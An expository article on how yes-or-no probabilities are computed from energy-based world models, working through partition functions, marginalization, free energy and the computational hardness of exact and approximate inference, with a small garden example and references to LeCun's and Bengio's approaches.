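# Yes-or-no probabilities from energy-based world models and the sums hidden inside them

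## World states, energies and yes-or-no questions

An energy-based model is a statistical model built around a function that takes a complete description of a situation and returns one number, the energy. The energy is low when the parts of the description fit together and high when they clash. The name comes from statistical physics, where a state of a system is more probable the lower its energy. In machine learning, the description might be a photograph with its label, a paragraph of text or the path of a robot arm. If the description covers everything the model represents about some part of the world, the model is an energy-based world model.

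People often want such a model to give them only the probability that some statement is true, such as that it will rain or that a proposed action would hurt someone, rather than a full description of a situation. The model scores whole situations, so they have to compute this probability from those scores. The last step is a single division, but the steps before it may not be as easy.

### A garden with eight states

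A simple model of a garden has three yes-or-no variables: whether it is raining, whether the sprinkler is on, and whether the grass is wet. A *world state*, written w, assigns a value to every variable in the model. For example, "raining, sprinkler off, grass wet" is a world state, but "raining" alone is not. The three variables make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 world states, and the energy function E(w) assigns a number to each. The energies below are invented but follow a sensible pattern. The most ordinary state, dry grass with no rain and the sprinkler off, has the lowest energy. Grass that is wet with no rain and the sprinkler off, or dry in the rain, adds energy.

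| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Energy E(w) | Weight exp(−E(w)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | off | dry | 0.0 | 1.0000 |
| no | off | wet | 4.0 | 0.0183 |
| no | on | dry | 4.0 | 0.0183 |
| no | on | wet | 1.0 | 0.3679 |
| yes | off | dry | 3.0 | 0.0498 |
| yes | off | wet | 1.2 | 0.3012 |
| yes | on | dry | 6.0 | 0.0025 |
| yes | on | wet | 1.5 | 0.2231 |

The last column holds each state's *weight*, exp(−E(w)). One extra unit of energy divides the weight by about 2.72. Weights are not yet probabilities, because they do not add up to 1. Their total here is 1.9811, and this total over all world states is the *partition function*, written Z. Dividing by it gives the probability of a state:

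P(w) = exp(−E(w)) / Z

The most ordinary state therefore has probability 1/1.9811, or about 0.50. Physicists call this rule the Gibbs distribution. When the variables are continuous, an integral replaces the sum, and the rule works only if that integral is finite, as *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) points out.

A *proposition* is a statement that is true in some world states and false in the rest. "It is raining" is true in four of the eight states, and "The grass is wet although it is not raining" is true in two. For the arithmetic, a proposition is just a way of sorting the states into a yes group and a no group. Eight states can be sorted in 254 ways if neither group may be empty, and the same eight energies are enough to answer all 254 questions. Much of the appeal of putting knowledge into an energy function is that nobody has to choose the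 questions in advance.

The *mass* of a side is the total weight of the states in its group. For rain, the yes side has mass Z_yes = 0.0498 + 0.3012 + 0.0025 + 0.2231 = 0.5766, and the no side has mass Z_no = 1.4045. The probability follows at once:

P(yes) = Z_yes / (Z_yes + Z_no) = 0.5766 / 1.9811 ≈ 0.29

The same answer is often more convenient as *log odds*, the natural logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), which equals log Z_yes − log Z_no. For rain in the garden it comes to −0.89. (The unit is the *nat*, and zero would mean even odds.)

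The question mentioned only rain, so the calculation summed over all four combinations of values for the sprinkler and the grass, once with rain and once without. Summing, or integrating, over every variable that a question does not mention is called *marginalization*.

Most real questions also come with context. Suppose someone sees wet grass. *Conditioning* on that means removing the four dry-grass states and leaving the energies of the others unchanged. The remaining weights add up to 0.9105, of which rainy states account for 0.5243, so the probability of rain rises from 0.29 to 0.58. Dai and Du (2026) stress in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the same energy function defines the joint distribution and every conditional one, and only the partition function changes. A new context therefore requires no retraining, but it does require computing a new total.

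### Two outcomes, many states

With eight states, these sums can be done by hand. Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 19*, works through the same brute-force sums for a tiny model of binary variables, then warns that they are impractical in general because the number of configurations grows exponentially. A garden with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states. With 300 it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Only the totals become hard to compute. *Probabilities, Energy, Boltzmann, and Partition Function*, a teaching note hosted at the Technical University of Berlin, explains that the energy of one state depends on that state alone, while the partition function is a property of the whole energy function.

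Images and texts are the standard examples of sums with too many terms to compute. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare predicting the next word of a sentence with predicting the next hundred. A language model can list a probability for every word in a 50,000-word dictionary, but there are around 10⁴⁷⁰ possible hundred-word continuations, too many to list. Yann LeCun makes the same comparison with video in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), saying that a distribution over words is easy because there are finitely many of them, while one over all possible frames is intractable.

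In his remark about words, LeCun does not go as far as saying that people who only want yes-or-no probabilities can ignore the partition function, though a reader might naturally infer it. If fifty thousand outcomes are manageable, two should be trivial, because normalizing two numbers only requires dividing each by their sum. The partition function would then be a problem for people who want to generate images, but not for those who only want answers to yes-or-no questions.

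Some models assign just one energy to yes and one to no. LeCun and colleagues describe a detector that decides whether a face fills a small image window X. The energy of "face" is the output G(X) of a trained function, and the energy of "no face" is a fixed threshold T. Each energy gives one weight, so the probability of a face is exp(−G(X)) / (exp(−G(X)) + exp(−T)), with only two terms to sum in the denominator.

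The same tutorial then moves to a large picture in which a face might be anywhere. The model now has a hidden variable, the location, with K possible values, one for each window. The question is still whether there is a face, so there are still two answers. But if the probability is to take every location into account, the mass of the yes side is a sum of K terms, exp(−G(X₁)) + … + exp(−G(X_K)). The no side also has K terms, all equal to exp(−T). The amount of computation now depends on the number of values the hidden variable can take rather than the number of answers, though it is still negligible for a few thousand windows.

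In a world model, the hidden variables are all the variables the question leaves out. If the question is whether it is raining in the 300-variable garden, each of the two answers is consistent with 2²⁹⁹ states.

### LeCun: choosing without probabilities

One response is to avoid the sums by not asking for probabilities. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, has defended this approach for two decades. In his 2005 lecture slides, *Energy-Based Models*, he gave the example of a robot that meets an obstacle and must turn left or right. A distribution over steering angles is of little use to it. He advised building a machine to answer the simplest question that will do the job. If the job is to pick the best answer, the machine has to find the one with the lowest energy, which doesn't require normalization.

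The same approach works for yes-or-no questions. A face detector can report a face whenever an energy falls below a threshold. This gives an answer without a probability, but many purposes don't require one.

LeCun's argument against normalization also concerns errors in the energy function, not just the computation the sum requires. A badly trained model may give low energy to unrealistic regions of its state space. These errors do no harm if the search for the best answer never reaches those regions, but they can distort a probability, because normalization sums over every state. For example, a million unrealistic states with an energy of 10 each would never be chosen as the best answer, but their weights add up to 45, compared with 2 for the entire garden. Relying on a probability therefore means relying on the energy function being right almost everywhere.

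LeCun also acknowledges that energies in this approach have arbitrary units. The 2006 tutorial warns that this becomes a problem when one system's output has to be combined with another's or given to a human decision maker, and it calls normalization over all possible outputs the only consistent way to calibrate energies. The tutorial also says that probabilistic modeling has serious drawbacks and should be avoided when the application does not require it. Dawid and LeCun add that uncertainty is hard to read off an energy. To deal with mismatched units, they propose an architecture whose components never need to exchange uncalibrated outputs.

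His current work continues this approach. In the 2026 interview he describes a world model as something that takes a state and an imagined action and predicts the next state, in an abstract representation that drops unpredictable detail. A planner then searches for actions that reach a goal. This design is not meant to produce calibrated probabilities for arbitrary statements.

### Bengio: a probability for any statement

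*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and has no goals of its own. Given a question X, its context and a candidate answer Y, the system returns the probability of Y. One intended use is as a guardrail around other AI systems. It estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit.

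Picking the best-scoring explanation would work badly for this purpose. Suppose two explanations fit the evidence equally well and only one of them predicts harm. A system that commits to a single explanation will call the action safe or dangerous more or less by luck. Bengio and colleagues want it to average over both and report the overall probability of harm, which is substantial here. The limit also has to mean the same thing from one question to the next, and it might not if it were applied to raw energies in arbitrary units. LeCun's tutorial and Bengio's proposal agree that a case like this needs normalization.

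In the 2023 essay *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu argue for separating knowledge of how the world works from the machinery that uses it to answer questions. Language models combine the two. They say the world model could be an energy function E(query, solution), computed by a neural network, which measures how well a solution fits a query. A second network, the inference machine, learns to produce good answers quickly. Their example is Go, whose few rules make a very small world model, though playing well takes a very large network. They also write that exact inference generally becomes intractable even with a modest amount of knowledge.

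The 2025 proposal instead describes the world model as a generator of causal theories, each with a probability proportional to its prior plausibility times how well it predicts the data. That product is an unnormalized weight, so minus its logarithm can serve as an energy, and the arithmetic from the garden example still applies. The latest version of the design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses terms even closer to those of the garden example. It attaches a true-or-false variable to every valid statement in natural language, mathematics or code, and a world assigns true or false to all of them.

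In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that exact inference is intractable, and they use wet grass to explain why. One may know how to compute the probability that the grass is wet given that it is raining, but computing the probability of rain given wet grass is harder. The calculation has to cover all the other weather that might be responsible, such as snow, sleet and their combinations, and also causes not mentioned in the question, such as someone turning on the sprinkler. A question and its answer rarely fix every variable that matters, so an exact probability requires a sum over all the values of the unstated ones.

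In the eight-state garden, the sprinkler can't be left out of the calculation because the probability of rain given wet grass depends on it. That probability is 0.94 if the sprinkler is off and 0.38 if it is on. The overall answer, 0.58, is a weighted average of the two, and computing it requires the weights of all four wet-grass states. The easy direction in Bengio's example is the probability of wet grass given rain, which a causal model may state directly. An energy function does not, so in the garden that probability, 0.91, also has to be computed by summing over the sprinkler.

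The Scientist AI requires another sum, because its answer should average the predictions of all possible theories, each weighted by its probability. The 2025 paper calls this sum intractable too and proposes training a neural network to approximate the result. The 2026 design uses the same approach with two networks. The Predictor gives the probabilities, and the Explainer picks out a few unstated variables worth averaging over.

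## What the yes-or-no ratio cancels and what it leaves

As in the garden example, the probability of "yes" is the mass of the yes side divided by the total mass of both sides. Every world state falls on exactly one side, so that total is the partition function, Z = Z_yes + Z_no.

The same is true of a question with context. For rain given wet grass, the two masses are 0.5243 and 0.3862. Their sum, 0.9105, is the partition function restricted to the wet-grass states.

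This is bad news for anyone who planned to avoid the partition function by computing the two masses. But P(yes) doesn't depend on the size of either mass, only on their ratio r = Z_yes/Z_no:

P(yes) = r / (1 + r)

Adding 7 to every energy in the garden would divide both masses by about 1,100 and leave r, and therefore every answer, unchanged.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. The *free energy* of a side is minus the logarithm of its mass, F = −log Z_side, so the log odds are F_no − F_yes. With wet grass, the free energies are 0.65 for rain and 0.95 for no rain, so the log odds of rain are 0.31, which corresponds to the 58 percent from before. Physicists have ways to estimate such a difference without knowing either free energy. Any factor the two masses share cancels, which gives some hope of finding the answer with little computation.

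### A thousand variables that drop out

Sometimes nearly everything drops out. Suppose a model has one variable x for rain (1 for yes, 0 for no) and a thousand other yes-or-no variables, written together as u. The others depend on one another in a complicated way, through an energy G(u) that nobody knows how to sum. Rain has nothing to do with any of them, so the total energy is

E(x, u) = a·x + G(u)

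Let S be the sum of exp(−G(u)) over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings of the other variables, about 10³⁰¹ terms. The no side has mass S and the yes side has mass exp(−a)·S. Then

P(yes) = exp(−a)·S / (exp(−a)·S + S) = exp(−a) / (1 + exp(−a))

If a = 0.89, the probability of rain is 0.29, which a pocket calculator can compute. The partition function is (1 + exp(−a))·S, which is as hard to compute as S. So the probability can be easy to compute even when the partition function is hard.

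Context can also make terms cancel. Osogami (2017), in *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models*, shows this for the Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units. Each unit that is on contributes a fixed amount to the energy (its bias), and so does each pair of units that are on together (their weight). Once an observation fixes some of the units, any term that involves only those units has the same value in every remaining state, so it cancels. A weight between a fixed unit and a free one becomes a shift in the free unit's bias.

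If the observation fixes every unit but one, no hidden sum remains. In the garden example, once we know that the sprinkler is off and the grass is wet, only two states are possible, with energies 1.2 and 4.0, so the log odds of rain are the difference, 2.8. Dai and Du describe a training method called pseudolikelihood that relies on this. It predicts each variable from all the others, so each normalizing sum runs only over that variable's possible values.

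The weights among the free units stay as they were, however, and they are what causes trouble when a lot is unobserved. Going back to the thousand entangled variables, let one of them, u₁, stand for whether the river is high, and lower the energy by c whenever it is raining and the river is high:

E(x, u) = a·x + G(u) − c·x·u₁

The no side still has mass S. On the yes side, the states with a high river now have exp(c) times the weight they had before. If q is the probability that the river is high when it isn't raining, the ratio becomes

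Z_yes / Z_no = exp(−a) · (1 − q + q·exp(c))

S cancels again, but q doesn't, and q is itself the answer to a yes-or-no question about the thousand entangled variables. With a = 0.89 and c = 3, the probability of rain could be anything from 0.29 (if q is 0) to 0.89 (if q is 1). A single link between rain and one of these variables is therefore enough to make the probability hard to compute again. If rain affects many of the variables, q is replaced by an average over all their joint settings.

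A weak link affects the answer less. With c = 0.1, the probability of rain lies between 0.29 and 0.31 whatever q is, because the link can't move the log odds by more than c. A question can therefore take almost no computation to answer even when the cancellation isn't exact. Unfortunately, a question like "Would this action hurt someone?" is interesting largely because the answer depends strongly on things nobody has observed.

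### One good state against a thousand mediocre ones

When the sums are too hard to compute, one shortcut is to find the lowest-energy state on each side and compare only those two. This search can also be hard, but there are many methods for it. LeCun and colleagues list dynamic programming, gradient methods, graph cuts and simulated annealing, among others.

The shortcut can fail badly. Suppose "yes" is true in one state, with energy 0, and "no" is true in 1,000 states, each with energy 5. The best yes state has weight 1 and the best no state has weight exp(−5), or about 0.0067, so the shortcut gives yes a probability of 1/1.0067, or 99.3 percent. But the no side's mass is 1,000 times exp(−5), or about 6.74, so the correct probability of yes is 1/7.74, or 12.9 percent.

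Each no state is a much worse fit than the yes state, and there are enough of them to win anyway. A group of n states with the same energy e has mass n·exp(−e), so its free energy is e − log n. For the no side that is 5 − 6.91 = −1.91, against 0 for the yes side. The yes side is ahead by 5 nats in depth, and the no side is ahead by 6.91 nats in number. The two sides would be about even if there were 148 no states. (When the energies within a side differ, the free energy is their average under the model minus the entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the states.)

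This can happen even with four states. In the garden with wet grass, the state with the lowest energy is "no rain, sprinkler on", at 1.0, and the best rainy state is at 1.2. The shortcut therefore gives rain a probability of 45 percent and favors "no". The full sum gives 58 percent and favors "yes", because both rainy states have fairly low energies, 1.2 and 1.5, while the other dry state, at 4.0, adds little.

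The shortcut's result also depends on how finely a model divides each side into states. If a model has a single no state of energy −1.91 and a single yes state of energy 0, summing and comparing the best states both give yes a probability of 12.9 percent. Suppose a modeler then adds irrelevant detail that splits the no state into a thousand equally likely variants, each with energy 5. The total weight of "no" hasn't changed, so the sum still gives 12.9 percent, but the shortcut gives 99.3 percent because it compares yes with only one of the thousand variants.

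Dai and Du represent the statement "A or B" by a soft minimum, −log(exp(−E_A) + exp(−E_B)), which is at most log 2, or 0.69, below the smaller of the two energies. A side's free energy is the same formula with one term for each state, so with n states it can be as much as log n below the lowest energy. In the 300-variable garden, each answer to the rain question has 2²⁹⁹ states, so the shortcut of using the lowest energy can be off by as much as about 207 nats on each side. The error is usually smaller, and some of it cancels if the two sides are similarly broad. It cancels completely in the model where rain is independent of everything else. The lowest energies there are a + min G and min G, which differ by a, so the shortcut gives the right answer.

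The same thing happens with continuous variables, where the width of a low-energy region takes the place of the number of states. In one illustration, Dai and Du add up the weights in a narrow well and a broad well whose lowest energies are both zero. The broad well has 72 percent of the total. If the narrow well were "yes" and the broad one "no", comparing only their lowest energies would give even odds.

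### Minimizing or summing over what is hidden

The shortcut and the full sum correspond to the two treatments of hidden variables in the 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues. Their default is to minimize. The energy of an answer is the lowest energy that any setting of the hidden variables can achieve together with it. They also allow for marginalizing when the best setting is ambiguous, and then the energy of an answer becomes

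F = −(1/β) · log Σ exp(−β·E)

where the sum runs over the hidden settings. The number β is the inverse temperature, which has been 1 in all the examples so far. Raising it exaggerates the differences between energies, until only the lowest one matters and F becomes the minimum. Minimization is therefore the zero-temperature limit of marginalization.

For the thousand "no" states of energy 5, the formula gives F = 5 − 6.91/β. The "yes" side has only one state, with energy 0, so its free energy is 0 at any temperature.

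| β | Free energy of "no" | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8.82 | 1.2% |
| 1 | −1.91 | 12.9% |
| 2 | 1.55 | 95.7% |
| 10 | 4.31 | over 99.99% |
| no limit | 5 | 100% |

The shortcut's 99.3 percent isn't in the table because the shortcut mixes two temperatures. It treats the hidden variables as if the temperature were zero, then turns the two remaining energies into a probability at temperature 1. If a modeler has fitted the energies so that exp(−E) is proportional to probability, any β other than 1 gives the answers of a different model, so raising β to make the problem easier changes the model.

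Dawid and LeCun illustrate the difference between minimizing and marginalizing with a model that has learned an ellipse. The hidden variable is an angle, and the energy of a point is its squared distance to the place on the ellipse at that angle. Minimizing over the angle gives the squared distance to the nearest place on the ellipse, while marginalizing adds up contributions from every angle. If the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, its center and a point two units from the center are both one unit from the nearest part of the circle, so they have the same energy after minimizing. But the center is one unit from every part of the circle, so after marginalizing at β = 1 it has about 4.8 times the weight of the outer point.

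People minimize mostly to save computation. In a 2020 lecture, LeCun says that computing the free energy is probably intractable in most cases, and Dawid and LeCun write that people working in high dimensions usually replace it with the minimum, which is easier to compute. LeCun also repeats his case for deciding without probabilities, this time using the example of a car. If left has probability 0.8 and right has 0.2, the car will turn left whatever the exact numbers are.

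The car argument works if the lowest-energy answer is also the most probable one. With hidden variables it may not be, as the wet grass example showed. LeCun's reply is that if people train a whole system to make decisions by minimizing energy, training will adjust the energies until the minimum picks the right decision. Nobody meant those energies to be summed, and summing them can give nonsense.

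Suppose the tutorial's face detector has 1,000 windows and a threshold T of 5. One window clearly contains a face and has energy 0, while the others have very high energies. Minimizing finds the face, but summing gives a probability of only 12.9 percent, because the no side includes a copy of the threshold for every window. The numbers are the same as in the earlier example, but this time the sum gives the unreasonable answer. An absent face has no location, and the thousand copies are an artifact of how the formula uses the location variable. Someone who intended to sum would count "no face" once, or add log 1,000 to the threshold. The sum gives the correct probability for the energy function as written, but that probability is useful only if the function's designer considered how many states each side should have.

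### Energies over answers and energies over worlds

A yes-or-no question needs only two terms when the energy function is an *energy over answers*. This kind of function takes a question and an answer, so it has just two values for each question, E(question, yes) and E(question, no), as in the face detector for a single small window. An *energy over worlds* takes a complete world state, and the question comes later.

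*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) treats the scores that an ordinary image classifier gives to labels, with the sign reversed, as energies of image-label pairs. This defines a joint distribution over images and labels, whose normalizing constant involves an integral over all possible images. That constant cancels in the probability of a label given an image, leaving only the usual normalization over a short list of labels. Adding the same number to all the scores for one image doesn't change its label probabilities, but it does change the probability that the joint model assigns to the image itself.

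An energy over answers agrees with an energy over worlds only if both give the same log odds:

E(question, no) − E(question, yes) = F_no − F_yes

E(question, yes) must therefore equal F_yes plus some constant, and E(question, no) must equal F_no plus the same constant. The constant can be any number because it cancels in the ratio, like a number added to all of a classifier's scores. Apart from that constant, each answer's energy must already be the free energy of its side. Dawid and LeCun derive the general form in an appendix, where marginalizing over hidden variables leaves a Gibbs distribution over the answers with the free energy in place of the original energy. Osogami derives the same result for the hidden units of a Boltzmann machine.

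In the thousand-state example, E(question, no) has to be 1.91 lower than E(question, yes), even though every no state is 5 higher than the yes state. Comparing a typical state from each side won't give that number. It takes doing the sum, finding a formula for it, or training a network whose outputs approximate it. The final division has only two terms because each term already sums over all the states with that answer.

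Bengio and Hu suggest a function E(query, solution) as a world model but leave open whether a solution is just an answer, such as "yes", or a full account of what is going on. If it is just an answer, the energy must already include the sum over all accounts that give that answer. If it is a full account, the probability of "yes" is still a sum over every account in which the answer is yes.

A language model that writes one word at a time must score the first word before it has written the rest, so that score has to account for every way the text could continue. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation, and each complete text has an energy. One text begins with "yes" and has energy 0, and a thousand begin with "no" and have energy 5 each. The text that begins with "yes" is the most probable, at 12.9 percent, compared with 0.09 percent for each of the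 others. But the first word is "no" with probability 87.1 percent, because the probabilities of the thousand texts add up.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) makes this relationship exact by establishing a one-to-one correspondence between models that predict the next word and energy functions over whole sequences. The paper also shows that this correspondence is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, a formula from reinforcement learning in which the value of a choice is its immediate reward plus the logarithm of a sum over everything that could follow. The scores that a language model normalizes therefore already include the sum over continuations, though LeCun is right that normalizing them over a dictionary is easy.

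## Whether a yes-or-no answer is easier than the partition function

A single yes-or-no question can be much easier to answer than the partition function is to compute, as in the model with a thousand unrelated variables. But people build world models to answer many questions, most of which nobody has thought of yet, so the better comparison is between a method that answers any yes-or-no question and one that computes any partition function. Someone who has either method can get the other with little extra work.

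Computing a yes-or-no probability from partition functions is easier than the reverse. The total weight of the yes states, Z_yes, is itself a partition function over fewer states. If a program can only sum over all states, adding a large penalty, such as 1,000, to the energy of every no state makes their weights negligible, so the program returns Z_yes. Penalizing the yes states instead gives Z_no. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) follows the same pattern, using an energy function over whole sentences to express each next-word probability as a ratio of two such sums.

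### Recovering Z from yes-or-no answers

For the other direction, suppose someone has a program that answers any question about the eight-state garden, in any context, but never prints a total. They pick one state, such as no rain, sprinkler off and dry grass, which has energy 0 and therefore weight 1. Then they ask about its variables one at a time, adding each value to the context of the next question.

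| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it dry weather? | 0.709 |
| Given no rain, is the sprinkler off? | 0.725 |
| Given no rain and the sprinkler off, is the grass dry? | 0.982 |

The product of the three answers is 0.5048. By the chain rule of probability, this is the probability of the whole state. A state's probability is its weight divided by Z, so Z must be 1/0.5048, or 1.981, the same total that came from adding up all eight weights. With n variables, the formula is

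Z = exp(−E(w)) / [P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

In the 300-variable garden, Z could be computed from 300 answers instead of a sum of 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms. So if Z is infeasible to compute, at least one of those answers must be too.

The hard questions are the early ones, where the context fixes little and nearly everything else is hidden. The final question has only two states to compare, and the one before it has four. Even twenty questions from the end, there are only about a million states, which a laptop can sum.

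The procedure also tolerates some error. If each of the 300 answers is off by 1 percent of its value, the errors multiply to a factor of at most about 20, or 3 nats. This is small for a total that might otherwise be uncertain by hundreds of nats.

The Scientist AI is meant to give this kind of conditional answer. If its answers were exact for some energy function, its users could calculate the partition function from them. Bengio and colleagues expect its answers to approach the right ones as it gets more computing power. This is compatible with the reduction, but it doesn't establish how much computing power would be needed.

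### One answer can be enough

The procedure needs 300 answers, most of them with a long list of conditions, while someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only one. A single answer can be easier to compute than the partition function, as it is for the question about rain in the thousand-variable model.

Limiting a general method to one question per model doesn't make the problem easier, because the model can be changed so that a single answer contains the whole partition function. For example, we can add a switch to the garden. When the switch is off, the eight states have their usual energies. When it is on, only one state is possible, with energy 0. The off states have a total mass of 1.9811 and the on state has a mass of 1, so the probability that the switch is off is 0.6646. The odds are 0.6646/0.3354, or 1.98, which is Z for the original garden.

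This took one question with no context. The same construction works for 300 variables, and anyone who can program the original energy function can program the new one. An algorithm that returned the exact probability of one chosen variable for any energy function could therefore compute any partition function.

### What makes counting hard

The reduction shows that the two tasks are about equally hard, but not that either is hard. Most of the evidence that they are hard comes from *Bayesian networks*. These models list the variables in some order and give each one a table of probabilities that depends on a few earlier variables, called its parents. In a Bayesian network for the garden, the probability of rain might depend on no other variable, the sprinkler's on rain, and the grass's on both rain and the sprinkler.

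In a Bayesian network, the probability of a complete world state is the product of the relevant table entries. If we define the energy as minus the logarithm of that product, the partition function Z is always 1. Some questions about Bayesian networks are still hard to answer, so computing Z is not the only obstacle.

A yes-or-no probability is no easier to compute than the partition function, because a network can encode a logical formula. Let A, B and C be fair coins. Let D be true if A or B is true, E if B or C is true, and F if both D and E are true. F is then the value of the formula "(A or B) and (B or C)". Five of the eight ways the coins can land make it true, so P(F) = 5/8. With 300 coins and a longer formula, the network is still small enough to write down, but P(F) is the number of coin settings that make the formula true, divided by 2³⁰⁰. Computing P(F) therefore means counting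 those settings.

Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Class | Typical problem about a formula | The same question about P(F) |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Does any setting make it true? | Is it above 0? |
| PP | Do at least half the settings make it true? | Is it at least 1/2? |
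| #P | How many settings make it true? | What is it exactly? |

A problem is *hard* for a class if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in that class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). Problems that are hard for PP or #P are at least as difficult.

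Computing an exact probability in a Bayesian network is #P-complete, a result that Littman (1999), in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability*, credits to Dan Roth. An earlier version of Roth's work, *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993), proves that counting solutions is intractable even for some formulas where finding one is trivial. The formula with A, B and C is of this kind. It contains no negations, so setting every variable to true works, however long the formula gets. Counting the settings that work is intractable for such formulas in general, and Roth proves that even approximating the count is intractable for most of his restricted classes.

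For models like these, LeCun's approach of searching for the best state saves work. But a quick way to find the lowest energy on each side is no evidence that the probability is feasible to compute.

A guardrail might only have to check whether a probability is above a limit. Littman reports that even this threshold question is PP-complete, by a reduction he developed with Majercik and Pitassi. He also points out that binary search turns threshold answers into exact probabilities. With 300 coins, 301 well-chosen thresholds are enough to determine how many of the possible outcomes give a yes.

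The proof that threshold questions belong to PP shows where the difficulty lies. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes a procedure that simulates a single world. It draws values for the variables in order, using the tables, then checks whether the proposition is true. If it is, the procedure accepts with probability 1 − q/2, where q is the threshold, and otherwise with probability 1/2 − q/2. Overall, it accepts with probability

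1/2 + (P(yes) − q)/2

which is above one half exactly when P(yes) is above q.

Repeating a procedure that leans the right way and taking a majority vote does not always give a reliable answer. If P(yes) is above the threshold by only 2⁻³⁰⁰, no feasible number of repetitions will reveal the lean. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, uses this to distinguish PP from BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve efficiently. In BPP, the lean has to be large enough for repetition to make the answer reliable.

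### Settling for an approximate answer

Such close calls rarely matter in practice. Someone who wants to block actions with more than a 1 percent chance of harm can probably accept missing one at 1.0001 percent. So perhaps the hardness results apply only when the answer must be more precise than anyone needs.

Kwisthout distinguishes two kinds of approximation. An answer has *additive* error ε if it is within ε of the true probability, so if ε is 0.02, 0.30 is a good answer when the true probability is 0.29. An answer has *relative* error ε if it is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true probability. For rare events, relative accuracy is much more demanding. An answer of 0 is within 0.01 of both one in a thousand and one in a million, even though the second is a thousand times smaller.

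For a question with no context, additive accuracy is easy in a Bayesian network. One can simulate many worlds from its tables and report the fraction in which the answer is yes. The number of simulations needed for a given error and confidence doesn't depend on the size of the network. Relative accuracy remains NP-hard, because an estimate within a fixed factor of the true probability is zero exactly when that probability is zero, so an estimate of P(F) would show whether the formula has a solution.

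So additive error is a weaker demand that makes an intractable problem easy, but only when the question comes without context. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard for any additive error below one half. A program that always prints "50 percent" is never wrong by more than one half, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on that program for every network and context. According to Kwisthout, their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents for each variable.

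A small example shows how conditioning causes this. An alarm goes off if a formula about 20 coin flips is true or if a backup event happens. The backup event is independent of the coins and has probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Given that the alarm has gone off, what is the probability that the formula is true?

If the formula has no solution, only the backup event could have set off the alarm, so the probability is 0. If it has at least one solution, it is true with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, about a million times as likely as the backup event, so the probability is at least 0.999999. An answer of 0.6 or 0.4 is enough to tell the two cases apart. Without conditioning on the alarm, the two possible values of P(F) might have been 0 and one in a million, which are too close to distinguish using an estimate with any reasonable additive error. Conditioning on a rare event increases the difference to almost 1.

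*Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) notes that threshold questions are PP-complete with or without context, even though the version with context is harder to approximate.

If the context is fairly probable, one can still simulate worlds and throw away those that contradict it. Wet grass has a probability of 0.46 in the garden, so nearly half the simulated worlds would be usable. A guardrail's context, such as the full text of a conversation and the files on a computer, would have a tiny probability, so almost all the simulated worlds would be thrown away. Relaxing the requirements in other ways may not help either. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that several relaxations used in practice don't make inference more efficient in complexity-theoretic terms.

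### An energy function comes without a sampler

Unconditional questions are easy in a Bayesian network because its tables can be used to sample a world one variable at a time. An energy function only scores complete worlds, and the thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) treats sampling them with the right frequencies as a separate problem.

Sampling garden states from the energies in the same way requires the probability of rain, then the probability of the sprinkler given whether it rained, and so on. The chain-rule procedure computed Z from the same kinds of probabilities. If they are known exactly, sampling a state only requires tossing a biased coin for each variable.

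An algorithm that answered questions without context for every energy function would also answer questions with context. Penalizing the states that contradict a context produces another energy function, and the original question can be asked of it without the context. In a Bayesian network, the corresponding step generally requires new tables, and computing them is hard.

Even a rough probability for the switch is enough to estimate Z. Suppose a model has 300 yes-or-no variables with energies between 0 and 1,000, and a program gives the probability that the switch is off to within 0.25. If we give the single "on" state an energy of c instead of 0, its weight becomes exp(−c). If the program's answer is at least 0.5, the true probability is at least 0.25, so Z is at least a third of exp(−c). If the answer is below 0.5, the true probability is below 0.75, so Z is less than three times exp(−c).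 A binary search over c therefore finds Z to within a factor of about three after about fourteen runs of the program. So for energy functions in general, estimating an unconditional probability with a rough additive error is no easier than finding a good relative approximation of the partition function.

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, prove such a result for a much simpler family of models. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a Boltzmann machine whose units are either visible or hidden, with links only between the two groups. For any setting of the visible units, a computer can quickly find its weight by summing over the hidden units. But assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate Z for all such machines, even to within a factor of exp(Kn), where n is the number of visible units and K is any constant.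 With K = 1 and 300 visible units, that factor is about 10¹³⁰.

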